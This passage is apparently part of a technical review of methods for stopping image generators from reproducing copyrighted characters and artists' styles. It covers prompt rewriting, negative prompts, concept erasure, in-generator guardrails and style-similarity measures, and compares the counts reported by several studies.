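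With rewriting, the average number of characters that appeared in the images fell from 30.33 to 14.33 of the fifty, or from 61 to 29 percent. The counts varied by only two or three characters between runs, so chance in the image generation can't explain the drop. But all the runs used the same fifty characters. If these were a random sample of famous characters, the true failure rate for rewriting could be from about 18 to 42 percent.

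GPT-4 wrote both the plain descriptions and the rewritten prompts, at about the same length and without the character's name. For the descriptions it had to say what the character looks like, and for the rewrites it had to describe a different character. The descriptions left between 21 and 24 characters recognisable, and the rewrites left 14. This rough comparison suggests that the benefit of rewriting came about as much from altering the description as from deleting the name. A rewriter that faithfully paraphrases the user's request would therefore lose a good part of that benefit.

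With rewritten prompts, the consistency score rose from 0.75 to 0.80. He and colleagues suggest that the longer prompts gave the generator more detail to work from. The measure is rather lenient, however, because any cartoon mouse meets the standard for Mickey Mouse.

### Adding a negative prompt

He and colleagues then tested different negative prompts, running each one with the character's name as the ordinary prompt and again with the rewritten version. In the table, "ten keywords" means the top five by embedding similarity plus the top five by LAION captions.

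| Negative prompt | Name as prompt: detected | CONS | Rewritten prompt: detected | CONS |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 30.33 | 0.75 | 14.33 | 0.80 |
| "Copyrighted character" | 30.33 | 0.74 | 17.33 | 0.80 |
| "Copyrighted character" and ten keywords | 23.33 | 0.72 | 7.00 | 0.81 |
| The character's name | 23.67 | 0.76 | 7.67 | 0.81 |
| The name and five LAION keywords | 20.67 | 0.75 | 5.00 | 0.81 |
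| The name and ten keywords | 20.67 | 0.72 | 4.33 | 0.81 |

The phrase "copyrighted character" did not help. People seldom use it in captions for pictures of Mario, so a generator is unlikely to associate it with him.

Negative prompts helped much less when the user's prompt still contained the name. The guidance formula explains part of this. If the prompt and the negative prompt are both "Mario", the network makes the same prediction *p* for each, and *w* × *p* + (1 − *w*) × *p* equals *p* at any guidance scale. The negative prompt then cancels guidance instead of pushing the picture away from Mario. The drop from 30.33 to 23.67 therefore probably happened because the generator followed its prompt more loosely. Adding keywords to the negative prompt makes the two texts differ, so guidance can push the picture away from the negative prompt, but the user's prompt still contains Mario's name.

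Once the rewriter has removed the name, the prompt and the negative prompt differ from the start, so the negative prompt can take effect. Rewriting the prompt and putting the name and ten keywords in the negative prompt left 4.33 of the fifty characters, under 9 percent. Using ten keywords without the name worked about as well as using the name without keywords (7.00 characters against 7.67). In both cases someone still has to know which character to avoid, since each character needs different keywords.

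Negative prompts also helped when the user supplied a description and nobody rewrote it. Adding the character's name as the negative prompt cut detections from 21.00 to 10.33, with no loss of consistency. For lists of twenty keywords, detections fell less, from 28.00 to 20.67.

In *Tackling Copyright Issues in AI Image Generation Through Originality Estimation and Genericization*, Chiba-Okabe and Su (2024) repeated the combined treatment on the same fifty characters and added a stricter consistency test, which compares the picture with everything in the user's prompt. For descriptions of about 50 words, this score fell from 0.82 to 0.73 on Playground v2.5 and from 0.83 to 0.72 on PixArt-α, although it rose slightly on Stable Diffusion XL. So a user who asks for a plumber will still get one, but probably without some of the details if the prompt described his clothes at length.

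### Why some rewrites failed

The sample rewrite for Mario breaks the instruction to describe a different character, because it gives him a red cap, moustache and blue overalls. GPT-4 even called the cap and moustache his "most distinctive features". The rewrite also mentions classic video games, which restores half of the "videogame, plumber" anchor.

Chiba-Okabe and Su used the same instructions and got similar results. Their Mario wears a red hat with a white "M" and carries a green pipe. Their Captain America has a star-covered blue costume, a red and white shield and an "A" on his helmet. GPT-4 did change Judy Hopps, the small rabbit police officer from Disney's *Zootopia*, by making her tall and blue-eyed, but it kept her grey fur and uniform.

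The demand for detail may be part of the reason, as with ChatGPT's own rewriter, because the request here was only a single name. A longer request, such as Mario repairing a sink in a flooded kitchen, would give GPT-4 something else to elaborate on. He and colleagues didn't test whether rewriting works better on requests like that.

To look for a pattern in the failures, the researchers counted how many of each character's top five LAION keywords appeared in the rewritten prompt. Prompts that still produced the character contained 0.667 of these keywords on average, and prompts that avoided it contained 0.387. This fits the idea that leftover keywords cause failures, but it is only a correlation. Some characters may be both easier for the generator to draw and harder to describe without their keywords. Ariel, for instance, is hard to describe without "mermaid", and the generator might draw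 her even if the word were left out.

These keywords can't be the whole explanation. Failed prompts contained 0.667 keywords on average, so at least a third of them contained none. In those cases the generator must have responded to other cues in the text or to a default association.

Ranking rewrites by embedding similarity gave similar results. He and colleagues generated 100 rewrites per character and ranked them by similarity to the name. The most similar rewrites produced 20 of the fifty characters, and the least similar still produced 12. A service that wrote 100 versions of every prompt and used only the one least similar to the name would, by this measure, do little better than ordinary rewriting, which produced 14.33 characters.

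A proper test of the keywords would delete only the keywords from the failed rewrites and generate the pictures again. The study's closest experiment is the one with negative prompts. Pushing the picture away from ten keywords, without using the name, halved the number of failures. Pushing it away from only the five LAION keywords left the number unchanged at 14.33. The keywords therefore seem to contribute to the failures, but a negative prompt also suppresses features that the rewritten text never mentioned, so deleting words from the text might not work as well.

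### Other generators

He et al. tested all five open generators with prompt rewriting plus a negative prompt containing the character's name and ten keywords. Chiba-Okabe and Su tested three of the same models with a negative prompt containing the name and five LAION keywords. The table shows how many of the fifty characters were detected.

| Generator | He and colleagues: name only | Rewriting and negative prompt | Chiba-Okabe and Su: name only | Rewriting and negative prompt |
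|---|---|---|---|---|
| Playground v2.5 | 30.33 | 4.33 | 39.3 | 6.7 |
| Stable Diffusion XL | 33.00 | 1.67 | 41.3 | 1.3 |
| PixArt-α | 24.67 | 4.67 | 28.0 | 2.7 |
| DeepFloyd IF | 33.67 | 2.00 | not tested | not tested |
| VideoFusion (video) | 28.33 | 11.33 | not tested | not tested |

The combination removed more than 80 percent of the recognisable characters from every image generator in both studies, which is good evidence that it works on models of this generation. It did worse on video, where 40 percent of the characters that had appeared when prompted by name were still recognisable. He and colleagues examined the first, middle and last frames of each clip and don't explain the difference.

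Neither study reports results for rewriting alone on these other models, so the fall from 30 to 14 was measured only on Playground v2.5. Rewriting probably helps on Stable Diffusion XL too, since the combination worked at least as well there, but how much it contributes is unknown.

Chiba-Okabe and Su's descriptions, which were about ten words shorter than those in the original study, produced only 13 or 14 characters on each model, compared with 21 to 24 in that study. In one case from their supplementary tests on Stable Diffusion XL, the prompt "an Italian plumber" tended to produce pictures closer to Mario than longer prompts that also mentioned his red hat, blue overalls and brown shoes. Cutting identifying features from a prompt can therefore make the image more like the character if the remaining phrase is itself strongly tied to that character.

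### How far to trust the counts

When the prompts were the characters' names, Chiba-Okabe and Su counted 39 characters in images from Playground v2.5, while He and colleagues had counted 30. Both studies used the same generator and main settings, so the most likely reason is that the later study used a different judge, GPT-4o. Changing the judge can evidently shift the count by nine characters, and the proportional reduction is more reliable than either total.

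AI judges have particular trouble with lookalikes, which a rewritten prompt often produces when it half succeeds. *Can Large Vision-Language Models Detect Images Copyright Infringement from GenAI?* (2025), by Qipan Xu and colleagues, tested seven models on pictures of five characters, including deliberately difficult lookalikes that human annotators had judged non-infringing. GPT-4o caught nearly all the real matches but also flagged many of the lookalikes. When given no examples, it was right about only 37 percent of the pictures it flagged as Batman and 71 percent of those it flagged as Mario. If GPT-4V made the same mistake, some of the 14 characters that survived rewriting were false alarms, and rewriting worked better than the score suggests.

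DETECT also isn't a legal test. Courts decide case by case whether a picture that GPT-4V recognises as Mario infringes Nintendo's rights.

He and colleagues supplied the right name for each negative prompt, but also tested whether a service could detect that a prompt referred to a character. A language model distinguished 200 descriptions of copyrighted characters from 200 ordinary prompts with 95 percent accuracy. It missed about 6 percent of the characters and wrongly flagged about 3 percent of the ordinary prompts. Searching a database of character descriptions for similar text was 93 percent accurate. These results are encouraging, since wrongly flagging a prompt would only add an unnecessary negative prompt. But each description was written to fit one character, which makes the task fairly easy. A two-word prompt such as "videogame, plumber" gives a detector much less information, and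 a service that recognises that it refers to a character would still have to work out which one.

All fifty characters are famous, which probably makes them harder to keep out of an image by rewriting the prompt, because the generator was trained on so many pictures of each one. The study doesn't show how well rewriting would work for a minor character from a small studio. It also didn't include any artists' styles or real people.

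### Commercial services and newer models

Tests of commercial services can't isolate the effect of rewriting, but they show what got past the companies' safeguards. In *Evaluating and Mitigating IP Infringement in Visual Generative AI*, Wang, Chen and colleagues (2024) had five people judge pictures of six characters. GPT-4 wrote descriptions that evoked each character without naming it. Given these descriptions, Midjourney produced a recognisable Mario 95 percent of the time and Stable Diffusion XL less than 10 percent. DALL·E 3 in ChatGPT still produced Mario 35 percent of the time and Spider-Man 83 percent, even though GPT-4 rewrote each request.

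Wang and colleagues also tried prompts containing only a character's name on the version of DALL·E 3 that OpenAI offered to developers. Depending on the character, between 83 and 100 percent of the pictures were recognisable, even though OpenAI's documentation said this version also rewrote prompts. Either the rewriter left the names in or it described the characters very faithfully.

The closest thing to a replication on newer models is a Sony AI study by Hoag, Modas and colleagues (2026). *Evaluating Intellectual Property Guardrails of Generative Image Models* tested fourteen generators in March 2026 on 201 characters, celebrities and logos. Prompts with a name produced something recognisable about 50 percent of the time, compared with 27 to 28 percent for prompts with only a description or keywords. Descriptions and keywords can therefore still produce a recognisable subject without its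 name on models released well after the original study. The table shows the results for prompts that listed keywords without the name.

| Generator | Superheroes and villains | Comic and cartoon characters | Video-game characters | Celebrities |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| FLUX.1-dev | 49% | 26% | 24% | 1% |
| GPT Image 1 | 25% | 33% | 41% | 16% |
| Imagen 4 | 56% | 41% | 51% | 11% |
| Nano Banana | 57% | 37% | 34% | 16% |
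| DALL·E 3 | 40% | 23% | 20% | 2% |
| Average of all fourteen | 47% | 27% | 28% | 7% |

Superheroes are the easiest to bring back, presumably because a costume is easy to describe. Faces are the hardest, as Wei and colleagues also found with a much older model. GPT Image 1's result on superheroes is inflated because it refused 40 percent of those prompts, and refusals count as successes here.

The rates are rough because Hoag and colleagues used an automatic judge that was right on only 68 percent of a separate set of test images. It also counted any known character, person or logo, even the wrong one. The descriptions came from a small language model that made mistakes, such as giving Wonder Woman golden hair. Well-known subjects appeared 1.7 times as often as less familiar ones, which supports the suspicion that the original fifty characters were a hard test, but the judge may also have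 failed to recognise some of the less familiar subjects.

Hoag and colleagues didn't switch a rewriter on and off, so they can't confirm that rewriting halves the count on newer models, but their figures for DALL·E 3 hint that it has some effect. The rates by category imply that DALL·E 3 produced something recognisable for a little under a fifth of prompts with a name, about the same as for prompts without one. They also imply that it refused only about a sixth of the named prompts. For most of the others it drew a picture with nothing recognisable, as one would expect if a rewriter had replaced the names with descriptions. FLUX.1-dev, which the researchers ran on their own machines without a rewriter, produced something recognisable for nearly half of the named prompts.

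## Experiments that add other controls to rewriting

Luxi He and colleagues combined rewriting with a negative prompt, which left far fewer characters in the images than rewriting alone. Later researchers have also told the generator to be original, picked among several finished images, and changed the model itself. Few of them tested rewriting alone for comparison, so their main results often don't show how much the new control adds to rewriting.

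### Asking for an original creation

Sarna and colleagues at the insurer Munich Re did run that comparison and reported it in December 2025. They tested the same fifty characters on Stable Diffusion 2, Stable Diffusion 3 and PixArt. Each request identified the character by name or by ten keywords, which for Mario included his red hat, moustache, blue overalls and white gloves. Some requests also asked for "an entirely original creation" with inventive shapes, different colours and fantastical clothing. Some used the character's name as a negative prompt.

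The paper's version of rewriting is its keyword prompts, which are crude because they replace the name with a list of retained cues and don't ask for a different character.

Human judges who knew all the characters decided whether each picture infringed. They assessed likeness rather than legal infringement, but this avoids the false positives that AI judges produce for lookalikes. The published rates are all multiples of 2 percent, so they convert exactly into counts out of fifty characters. Each cell below shows the count without the instruction to be original, then the count with it.

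| Prompt | Stable Diffusion 2 | Stable Diffusion 3 | PixArt |
|---|---|---|---|
| Name | 34 → 3 | 39 → 36 | 33 → 30 |
| Keywords | 6 → 2 | 19 → 18 | 16 → 14 |
| Name, with negative prompt | 6 → 0 | 8 → 4 | 22 → 9 |
| Keywords, with negative prompt | 2 → 0 | 5 → 2 | 5 → 2 |

Replacing the name with keywords cut the count by 82 percent on Stable Diffusion 2 and by about half on the other two models. He and colleagues had measured plain rewriting only on Playground v2.5, where it also removed about half the characters. These results confirm the effect on other models and with human judges.

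The instruction to be original worked very well on one model and hardly at all on the others. On Stable Diffusion 2 it cut the count from 34 to 3, even though the prompt still named the character. On Stable Diffusion 3 it cut the count by just 8 percent. Sarna and colleagues describe the Stable Diffusion 2 result as an 85 percent reduction, but their table gives 91 percent. They also point out that 3 is half of the 6 that remained with keywords, though a difference of three pictures could easily be chance.

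The researchers suggest that larger models memorise more, which makes it harder to steer them away from a name. But the instruction may also have worked better on Stable Diffusion 2 because they used that model to choose its wording. They had GPT-5 write five versions and kept the one that best balanced low infringement with relevance. To rule out this effect, they would have had to choose the wording with one set of characters and count infringements with another.

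They also tried "chain-of-thought" prompting, a technique borrowed from language models. The prompt told the generator to imagine a novel interpretation, add a creative twist, and check that the picture was legally distinct from the original. Unlike a language model, a diffusion model can't work through these steps in writing. Its text encoder converts the whole passage into numbers, and nothing checks the picture afterward. When this prompt included the character's name, 19 characters still appeared on Stable Diffusion 2 and 40 on Stable Diffusion 3, one more than with the name alone.

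Sarna and colleagues think the first instruction did better because it mentioned shapes, colours and clothing. Their pictures partly support this. Olaf, the snowman from *Frozen*, was no longer infringing once his colours and clothes changed, but Pikachu still was. If they are right, the useful part of the instruction works like good rewriting, by changing the features that identify the character.

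The negative prompt was a more dependable addition. Across the three models, keywords alone left 41 infringing pictures out of 150, and keywords with a negative prompt left 12. Adding the instruction to be original reduced the count to 4. Sarna and colleagues report a total reduction of 98 percent, but that figure doesn't appear in their table. The nearest is 97 percent, on Stable Diffusion 3 with the chain-of-thought wording. On Stable Diffusion 2, the count fell to zero.

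Some of the images counted as successes are useless. On Stable Diffusion 3, combining the character's name with a negative prompt sometimes produced only an empty background, probably because two prompts with the same name nearly cancel each other in the guidance formula. On Stable Diffusion 2, the negative prompt lowered the average relevance score of named requests by about 15 percent, while the instructions mostly lowered it by 5 percent or less. The guidance scale stayed at 7.5 throughout, so the paper's mistake about which way the scale works doesn't affect the counts.

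### The same idea against near-copies

In *Safer Prompts*, an earlier study from the same group, Reißinger, Li and colleagues (2025) gave Stable Diffusion 2 the captions of 5,000 training images and kept the 67 that had produced a picture very similar to a training image. One was "Vincent Van Gogh Cafe Terrace At Night". They then generated 75 pictures per caption with each of four wordings, or 5,025 pictures per wording, and counted how many passed a threshold for similarity to a training image.

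| Wording | Pictures above the threshold |
|---|---|
| Caption alone | 41.4% |
| Caption with a list of things to leave out | 34.8% |
| Caption with an instruction to be original | 20.4% |
| Caption with chain-of-thought steps | 9.6% |

The second wording is a negated prompt, though the paper calls it negative prompting. Its effect was not statistically significant. The other two wordings clearly moved the pictures away from the training images. The chain-of-thought wording also made the pictures less attractive, as measured by a program that predicts aesthetic ratings.

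These results don't show what an instruction adds to rewriting, because every wording kept the caption and any names in it. They do suggest that the labels for these techniques mean little. On the same model, chain-of-thought wording did better than the instruction to be original in this study and much worse in the later one, though the studies differed in both their measures and their exact wording. Sarna and colleagues had nearly the same originality instruction among their five candidates but chose another.

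### Picking the most generic of twenty pictures

Chiba-Okabe and Su kept the negative prompt and added a selection step at the end. Their method, PREGen, works as follows:

1. GPT-4 rewrites the request into a "clean" prompt that is meant to contain neither the character's name nor its protected features.
2. GPT-4 writes twenty variations of the clean prompt, in four batches of five. It sees the earlier ones in each batch, which encourages variety.
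3. The generator makes a picture from each variation, with the character's name and five keywords as the negative prompt.
4. A CLIP model turns every picture into a vector, and the program calculates each picture's average distance from the other nineteen.
5. The user receives the picture with the smallest average distance, and the system throws the rest away.

In symbols, with *s* for the cosine similarity between two pictures' vectors:

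originality of picture *i* = average of (1 − *s*(*i*, *j*)) over the other pictures *j*

The reasoning comes from copyright law, which gives strong protection to distinctive expression and little to common elements. A picture near the middle of the pictures the generator draws for "a mustachioed character" should have only common elements. A picture of Mario should be further from the middle, because few such characters also have his cap, gloves and overalls.

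This works only if Mario is unusual among the pictures. Suppose that two ordinary men with moustaches are 0.2 apart, two Marios are 0.1 apart, and a Mario is 0.4 from an ordinary man (invented numbers). If 4 of the 20 pictures show Mario, the average distance to the other pictures is 0.35 for a Mario and 0.24 for an ordinary man, so the user gets an ordinary man. If 9 show Mario, the averages are 0.27 and 0.29, so the user gets Mario. This happens without a majority because the pictures of Mario resemble each other more closely than the pictures of ordinary men do. When the generator strongly associates a prompt with a character, the selection step can therefore favor that character, as Chiba-Okabe and Su acknowledge. They vary the prompts partly to avoid relying on any one phrase that the generator associates with a character.

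The results are good, but the comparison starts from a low count. The table shows how many of the fifty characters GPT-4o still detected.

| Generator | Name: rewriting and negative prompt | Name: PREGen | Description: rewriting and negative prompt | Description: PREGen |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Playground v2.5 | 6.7 | 3.3 | 1.3 | 0.0 |
| PixArt-α | 2.7 | 1.0 | 1.0 | 1.0 |
| Stable Diffusion XL | 1.3 | 0.3 | 0.7 | 0.0 |

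With names as prompts, PREGen needed twenty pictures to at least halve the number of characters, a drop of one to three. Ten pictures were enough to match or beat the simpler method, but even that takes a lot of computation for a company that makes millions of pictures a day. The pictures matched the request about as well overall but tended to match its details less closely. Chiba-Okabe and Su warn that choosing the most typical picture could reinforce stereotypes about which kinds of people belong in a scene.

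They didn't test rewriting alone or PREGen without the negative prompt, so the value of selection on its own is unknown. They also didn't test artists' styles, which CLIP might suit poorly. Reißinger and colleagues chose CLIP to compare what pictures show rather than how an artist painted them. If all twenty pictures of a cat had Picasso's angular planes, the most generic one by CLIP's measure would still have them.

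### Blending the old prompt with the new

A rewriter that removes too much gives the user a dull or irrelevant picture. Roy, Mishra and colleagues (2025), in *Guardians of Generation*, tried to reduce this problem by reintroducing the original request. Their system first compares the request with a list of protected concepts and their synonyms, using numerical text vectors, and asks a language model whether the request breaks the policy. If either test flags the request, a language model rewrites it, and the system checks and rewrites it again until it contains nothing on the list.

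The text encoder then processes both versions, and the system blends the results:

blended prompt = (1 − *α*) × original + *α* × rewritten

The blend replaces the ordinary prompt in the guidance formula. At *α* = 0 it is the original prompt, including the protected name, and at *α* = 1 the method is the same as plain rewriting with a detector in front of it. The researchers favour values around 0.7, so about 30 percent of the blend comes from the original prompt that the system flagged.

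This should probably protect less than plain rewriting and follow the user's wishes more closely. The paper has no numerical results for *α* = 1, but its results for other values fit this expectation. In one test, the researchers described eleven cartoon characters to the FLUX generator without naming them.

| Weight on the rewritten prompt (*α*) | Detections | Consistency |
|---|---|---|
| 0.60 | 8 | 0.70 |
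| 0.65 | 8 | 0.71 |
| 0.70 | 3 | 0.74 |
| 0.75 | 2 | 0.67 |

Detections fell as the weight on the rewritten prompt increased, so rewriting alone might have produced as few detections or fewer. Consistency was highest at 0.70, which is the best argument for blending, though the differences are small.

The main tests covered 33 targets: characters, celebrities, brand logos and famous paintings. At the chosen settings, detections ranged from 1 to 9 on Stable Diffusion XL and from 3 to 7 on FLUX, depending on the guidance scale. Roy and colleagues give no count for the unprotected generators, so the reduction can't be calculated. They say their method prevents more than existing methods do, but they report no results for those methods. Protection also made each picture take four to five times as long to generate.

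The paper prints many of its rewritten prompts, and their quality is uneven even though the rewriter checks its own work. "Show me Mario" became "Show me the character", which keeps Mario out but gives the generator almost no information. A request for Keanu Reeves as Neo, from *The Matrix*, kept the dodged projectiles and the streams of green code. Leonardo DiCaprio became "a well-known actor", and Van Gogh's *The Starry Night* became "a famous artwork depicting a night sky". The words "well-known" and "famous" invite a default association, as OpenAI's "a famous pop-star" did.

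Yin, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *AMCR*, describe a more careful rewriter. A language model sorts the request into parts such as subject, clothing, colours and style. The system scores each phrase by its similarity to a list of risky phrases, starts with the riskiest, and ranks possible replacements:

score = *λ* × (reduction in risk) + (1 − *λ*) × (similarity in meaning to the old phrase)

*λ* sets how much weight safety gets relative to fidelity. The system adds the phrases it removes to the negative prompt. In the paper's example, a cheerful plumber with a red cap and blue overalls becomes a smiling technician with a neutral-coloured cap and a work uniform. The new colours remove cues that still pointed to Mario, and "technician" avoids the default association between "plumber" and him.

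The evidence that AMCR prevents copying consists of a few pictures. The paper's results table reports how accurately a separate component detects copies (73.5 percent on one dataset and 59.3 percent on another). Besides rewriting prompts, AMCR compares the developing picture with a reference image of the protected work and fine-tunes the generator to reduce the resemblance, so even a large test of the whole system would not show how much the rewriting contributes.

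### Erasing the concept from the model

Concept erasure changes the generator, so that a protected name should have less effect if it gets through. A widely used early method comes from Gandikota, Materzyńska and colleagues (2023), in *Erasing Concepts from Diffusion Models*. It needs only the name of the concept. A frozen copy of the model makes two predictions for a half-finished picture, one for the name and one for a blank prompt, and the method trains a second copy to answer the name with this:

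new prediction for the name = blank prediction − *η* × (old prediction for the name − blank prediction)

*η* sets the strength of the effect. If the frozen model predicts 3 for "Picasso" and 2 for a blank prompt (invented numbers again), then with *η* = 1 the new model learns to predict 1 for "Picasso". The arithmetic is similar to a negative prompt's, but the effect is part of the model's weights, so a company can release the weights without relying on users to keep a filter on.

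The effect depends on which layers are changed. One variant changes only the cross-attention layers, through which the words affect the picture. In the Van Gogh example, this removed his style when the prompt named him and mostly preserved other artists' styles. The other variant changes the remaining layers. It removed aspects of his style whatever the prompt said, but also removed them from pictures in many other artists' styles.

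Gandikota and colleagues recommend the first variant for artists. In a user study of five modern artists and artistic subjects, participants compared a picture with five real works, and the first variant removed the style better than using the artist's name as a negative prompt. But the prompts in that study named the artist. A service that already removes names from prompts gains little from a model that has unlearned the name. It needs protection against the description that the rewriter leaves in the prompt. The second variant suits that purpose better, but it damages other artists' styles.

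Filtering the training data is more drastic and takes much more computing. Gandikota and colleagues report that Stable Diffusion 2.0, whose developers removed explicit images before training, took 150,000 hours of processor time to train. On 4,703 test prompts, it still produced 417 images with exposed body parts, compared with 796 from version 1.4. This shows that a model can still produce much of what was filtered out, although the test covered nudity rather than artistic style, and the two versions differ in other ways.

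### Suppressing a style during generation

*From Concept Erasure to Style Purification* examines why styles are hard to erase without side effects. The researchers took a model that had unlearned a concept and copied its cross-attention layers, one at a time, into the original model to see how much of the erasure each layer accounted for. They did this for more than 70 concepts of each kind.

| | Artists' styles | Objects | Celebrities |
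|---|---|---|---|
| Share of the effect from the strongest layer | 21% | 26% | 72% |
| Share from the five strongest of sixteen layers | 66% | 70% | 89% |

A celebrity's face depends mostly on one layer, while a style is spread over many. Styles and objects differ much less from each other than from faces, so the paper's sharp contrast between styles and objects is somewhat overstated. When an object was erased, 39 percent of the damage to other concepts fell on closely related ones and 29 percent on distant ones. For styles, the figures were about 35 and 33 percent, so a developer who protects only the concepts closely related to an erased style would miss much of the damage.

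The paper's alternative, CAPE, leaves the weights unchanged and suppresses the style while the picture forms. For a Picasso cat, it would compare the model's internal activity for three requests: a cat in Picasso's style, something else in Picasso's style, and a cat in another style. It looks for patterns that the first two share and the first and third don't. Mathematically, these are the directions *u* that maximise a ratio:

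(what *u* captures of the shared style) / (overall activity along *u* + *λ* × what *u* captures of the shared content)

CAPE keeps the fifteen best directions. During generation, it subtracts the activity along them from self-attention, the mechanism through which different parts of a picture influence each other. It subtracts more where the style is strongest, such as in Van Gogh's swirling sky.

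The researchers compared CAPE with seven other methods on Stable Diffusion 1.4, using seven artists' styles. CAPE changed texture and brushwork the most by two measures, and the requested objects remained recognisable in 97.5 percent of cases, the highest score. It came third on two other measures that respond more to the overall impression of a style, one of which is designed to compare artistic styles. All four measure how far the picture or its style score moved, so they don't show whether a person would still recognise the artist.

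In a control experiment, suppressing randomly chosen directions still lowered the style score by 1.7 points, compared with 2.7 for the directions CAPE chose. More than half of CAPE's reduction may therefore come from disturbing the model, regardless of which directions are suppressed. CAPE's directions also responded about as strongly to shared content as to shared style, which the researchers attribute to how closely content and style are connected in these models.

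In the researchers' examples, CAPE weakened Van Gogh's style even when requests described his brushwork and colours without naming him. Filtering out references to the artist left his style in the pictures. The researchers give no counts for either method on these requests. CAPE took 81 seconds to prepare for one style and then added no noticeable time per picture.

The researchers expect CAPE to struggle with styles that depend on distorted objects, geometry or composition. This would include the Picasso cat, whose doubled face is part of its structure. Smoothing the brushwork would still leave the cat cubist.

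### Guardrails inside the generator

Some newer systems monitor the generator's internal activity for protected content. Zeyu Wang, Xiaodan Li and colleagues built one at Alibaba and tested it on five recent open models (*InGuard*, 2026). The system covers sexual content, gore and five characters: Snow White, Doraemon, the Minions, Elsa and SpongeBob.

A small classifier first reads the text encoder's output and decides whether the request is safe, risky or unacceptable. If the request is risky because of Elsa, the system replaces each word in turn to find which ones contribute most to her, then removes the part that points towards her from the numbers that encode those words. This rewrites the numbers rather than the words, and it can remove part of a word's meaning. About halfway through generation, a second classifier examines an estimate of the finished picture and stops the process if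 it finds protected content.

The edit alone turned between 30 and 68 percent of unsafe pictures into safe ones, depending on the model. With the complete system, 98 to 99 percent of results counted as safe, compared with 44 to 57 percent without any guardrail. Much of that gain comes from blocking, since a blocked request counts as safe. The figures combine characters with sexual and gory content, and the paper doesn't give the system's final results for characters separately.

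A conventional combination of prompt and image filters was nearly as safe, at 97 to 99 percent. *InGuard*'s main advantage was that it blocked or altered fewer harmless requests, 2.6 to 4.5 percent compared with 9.3 to 10.6 percent for the filters. It also saved at least half the generation steps on images it rejected midway.

The test provides less evidence about rewritten prompts. The requests for protected characters named them directly, and the researchers labelled descriptions of lookalikes, such as "a round blue robot animal without ears", as harmless, so the first classifier learns to let such descriptions through. A rewriter might well turn "Doraemon" into that phrase, and then only the check halfway through generation could catch an image that still showed Doraemon.

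That may not matter often. On the 7,501 prompts that weren't requests for any of the five, the unguarded models drew one at most 0.07 percent of the time. But most of those prompts may have had nothing to do with cartoon characters, and the AI judge counted only very close likenesses.

### What each control needs, and who can use it

Customers of a closed image service can change the prompts they send and decide what to do with the images they receive. Only the company running the service can access the text encoder, the weights or the image while it is being generated.

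| Control | What it must know about the target | What else it can damage | Can an outside customer use it? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Instruction to be original | Nothing | Relevance and sometimes visual appeal | Yes |
| Negative prompt | Name, preferably with keywords | Can leave an empty background | Only if the service offers one |
| PREGen | Name and keywords | Details of the request; needs twenty pictures | In full, only with negative prompts |
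| *Guardians of Generation* | Name and synonyms | Speed | No |
| AMCR | Risky phrases and a reference image | Not measured | No |
| Concept erasure | Name | Other styles and concepts | No |
| CAPE | Which style to suppress | Some content and structure | No |
| *InGuard* | A trained classifier for each character | Some harmless requests | No |
| Output check | What the target looks like | Harmless pictures, through false alarms | Yes, on pictures it receives |

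Most of these controls require identifying the target first. If a detector misses Mario in the prompt "videogame, plumber", the negative prompt stays empty and the name-based methods have no name to act on. An instruction to be original doesn't require identifying the target, but it was unreliable on the newer models.

Checks on the image don't depend on how the user phrased the request, so they can catch a default association that no one anticipated, if the check can recognise the target. They therefore complement rewriting, whether they run on the finished image, as OpenAI's do, or halfway through generation, as in *InGuard*. If a check finds Mario, the service can try a different rewrite instead of refusing the request.

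Using the same arrangement for artists would require a classifier that reliably recognises a style, ideally before the picture is complete. Alibaba's classifier covers five cartoon characters, all with fixed designs. A Picasso classifier would have to distinguish his work from Braque's and Gris's, and the service would still have to decide how much resemblance is too much.

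## Measuring whether an artist's style survives removal of the name

A service can check whether Mario is in a picture by looking for his cap, moustache and overalls. Claude Monet's style is harder to check for because it consists of habits of colour, brushwork, composition and subject rather than distinct parts, and a picture can show a few of these habits faintly. Other painters also shared most of them. Alfred Sisley, for example, was another Impressionist who painted rivers and countryside in oils, so a picture that looks like a Monet may look just as much like a Sisley.

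An artist's work also varies over time. Xing, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond Starry Night*, distinguish four periods of Van Gogh's work in France but found that generators given his name produce a narrow set of features. They gave several systems 358 prompts that named Van Gogh without asking for a period or motif. In 77 percent of the pictures from GPT-Image-2, the model behind ChatGPT Images 2.0, human annotators found at least one of four clichés: a *Starry Night* sky, a saturated blue and yellow palette, uniformly thick paint, or cypresses. When the language model Claude elaborated the prompts first, the figure was 76 percent. All these prompts kept the name, so they don't test the effect of removing it. But a removal test that checked only for these clichés would miss an imitation of Van Gogh's more muted Paris paintings.

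People also find it hard to judge whether a picture shows an artist's style. In *Safeguard Text-to-Image Diffusion Models with Human Feedback Inversion*, Kim, Jung and colleagues (2024) asked annotators to rank pictures by how strongly they showed an artist's style, because a yes-or-no question had no clear criterion. Other researchers showed 30 people without special training a picture and asked which of four others was by the same artist. The participants did worse than all but one of the computer programs tested.

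### How a style descriptor works

That comparison comes from *Measuring Style Similarity in Diffusion Models* (Somepalli, Gupta and colleagues, 2024), which introduced the most widely used measure of artistic style in generated images. The measure, called CSD (contrastive style descriptors), uses a neural network to turn each picture into a vector so that pictures in similar styles get similar vectors.

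The researchers started from CLIP, which responds strongly to what a picture shows, and trained it further on 511,921 images from the web, each with a caption containing at least one of 3,840 tags for artists, media and movements. Training moved the vectors of two images closer together if they shared a tag and further apart if they didn't. It also taught the network to give similar vectors to flipped, rotated and resized copies of the same image. The researchers didn't blur the copies or change their colours, since that would have taught the network to ignore style.

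To score a generated picture against an artist, they averaged the vectors of the artist's real paintings into a "prototype" and compared the picture with it:

style score = similarity between the picture's vector and the artist's prototype

The researchers used this to score imitations of 96 artists by Stable Diffusion 2.1. Imitations of Georges Seurat scored high, and those of the fantasy illustrator Greg Rutkowski scored low. The researchers learned only afterwards that Rutkowski's work had reportedly been left out of the model's training data, which is good evidence that the score measures something real. After inspecting the pictures, they hypothesized that a score below 0.5 means the style is absent and a score above 0.8 strongly indicates that it is present.

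CSD recognises artistic movements better than individual artists. In a collection of about 80,000 paintings by 1,119 artists, CSD's closest match to a painting was by the same artist 65 percent of the time, compared with 0.09 percent by chance. Most of its errors were between artists in the same movement. For example, it repeatedly confused Monet with Sisley and Gustave Loiseau, and Picasso with Braque.

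### What a high score can mean

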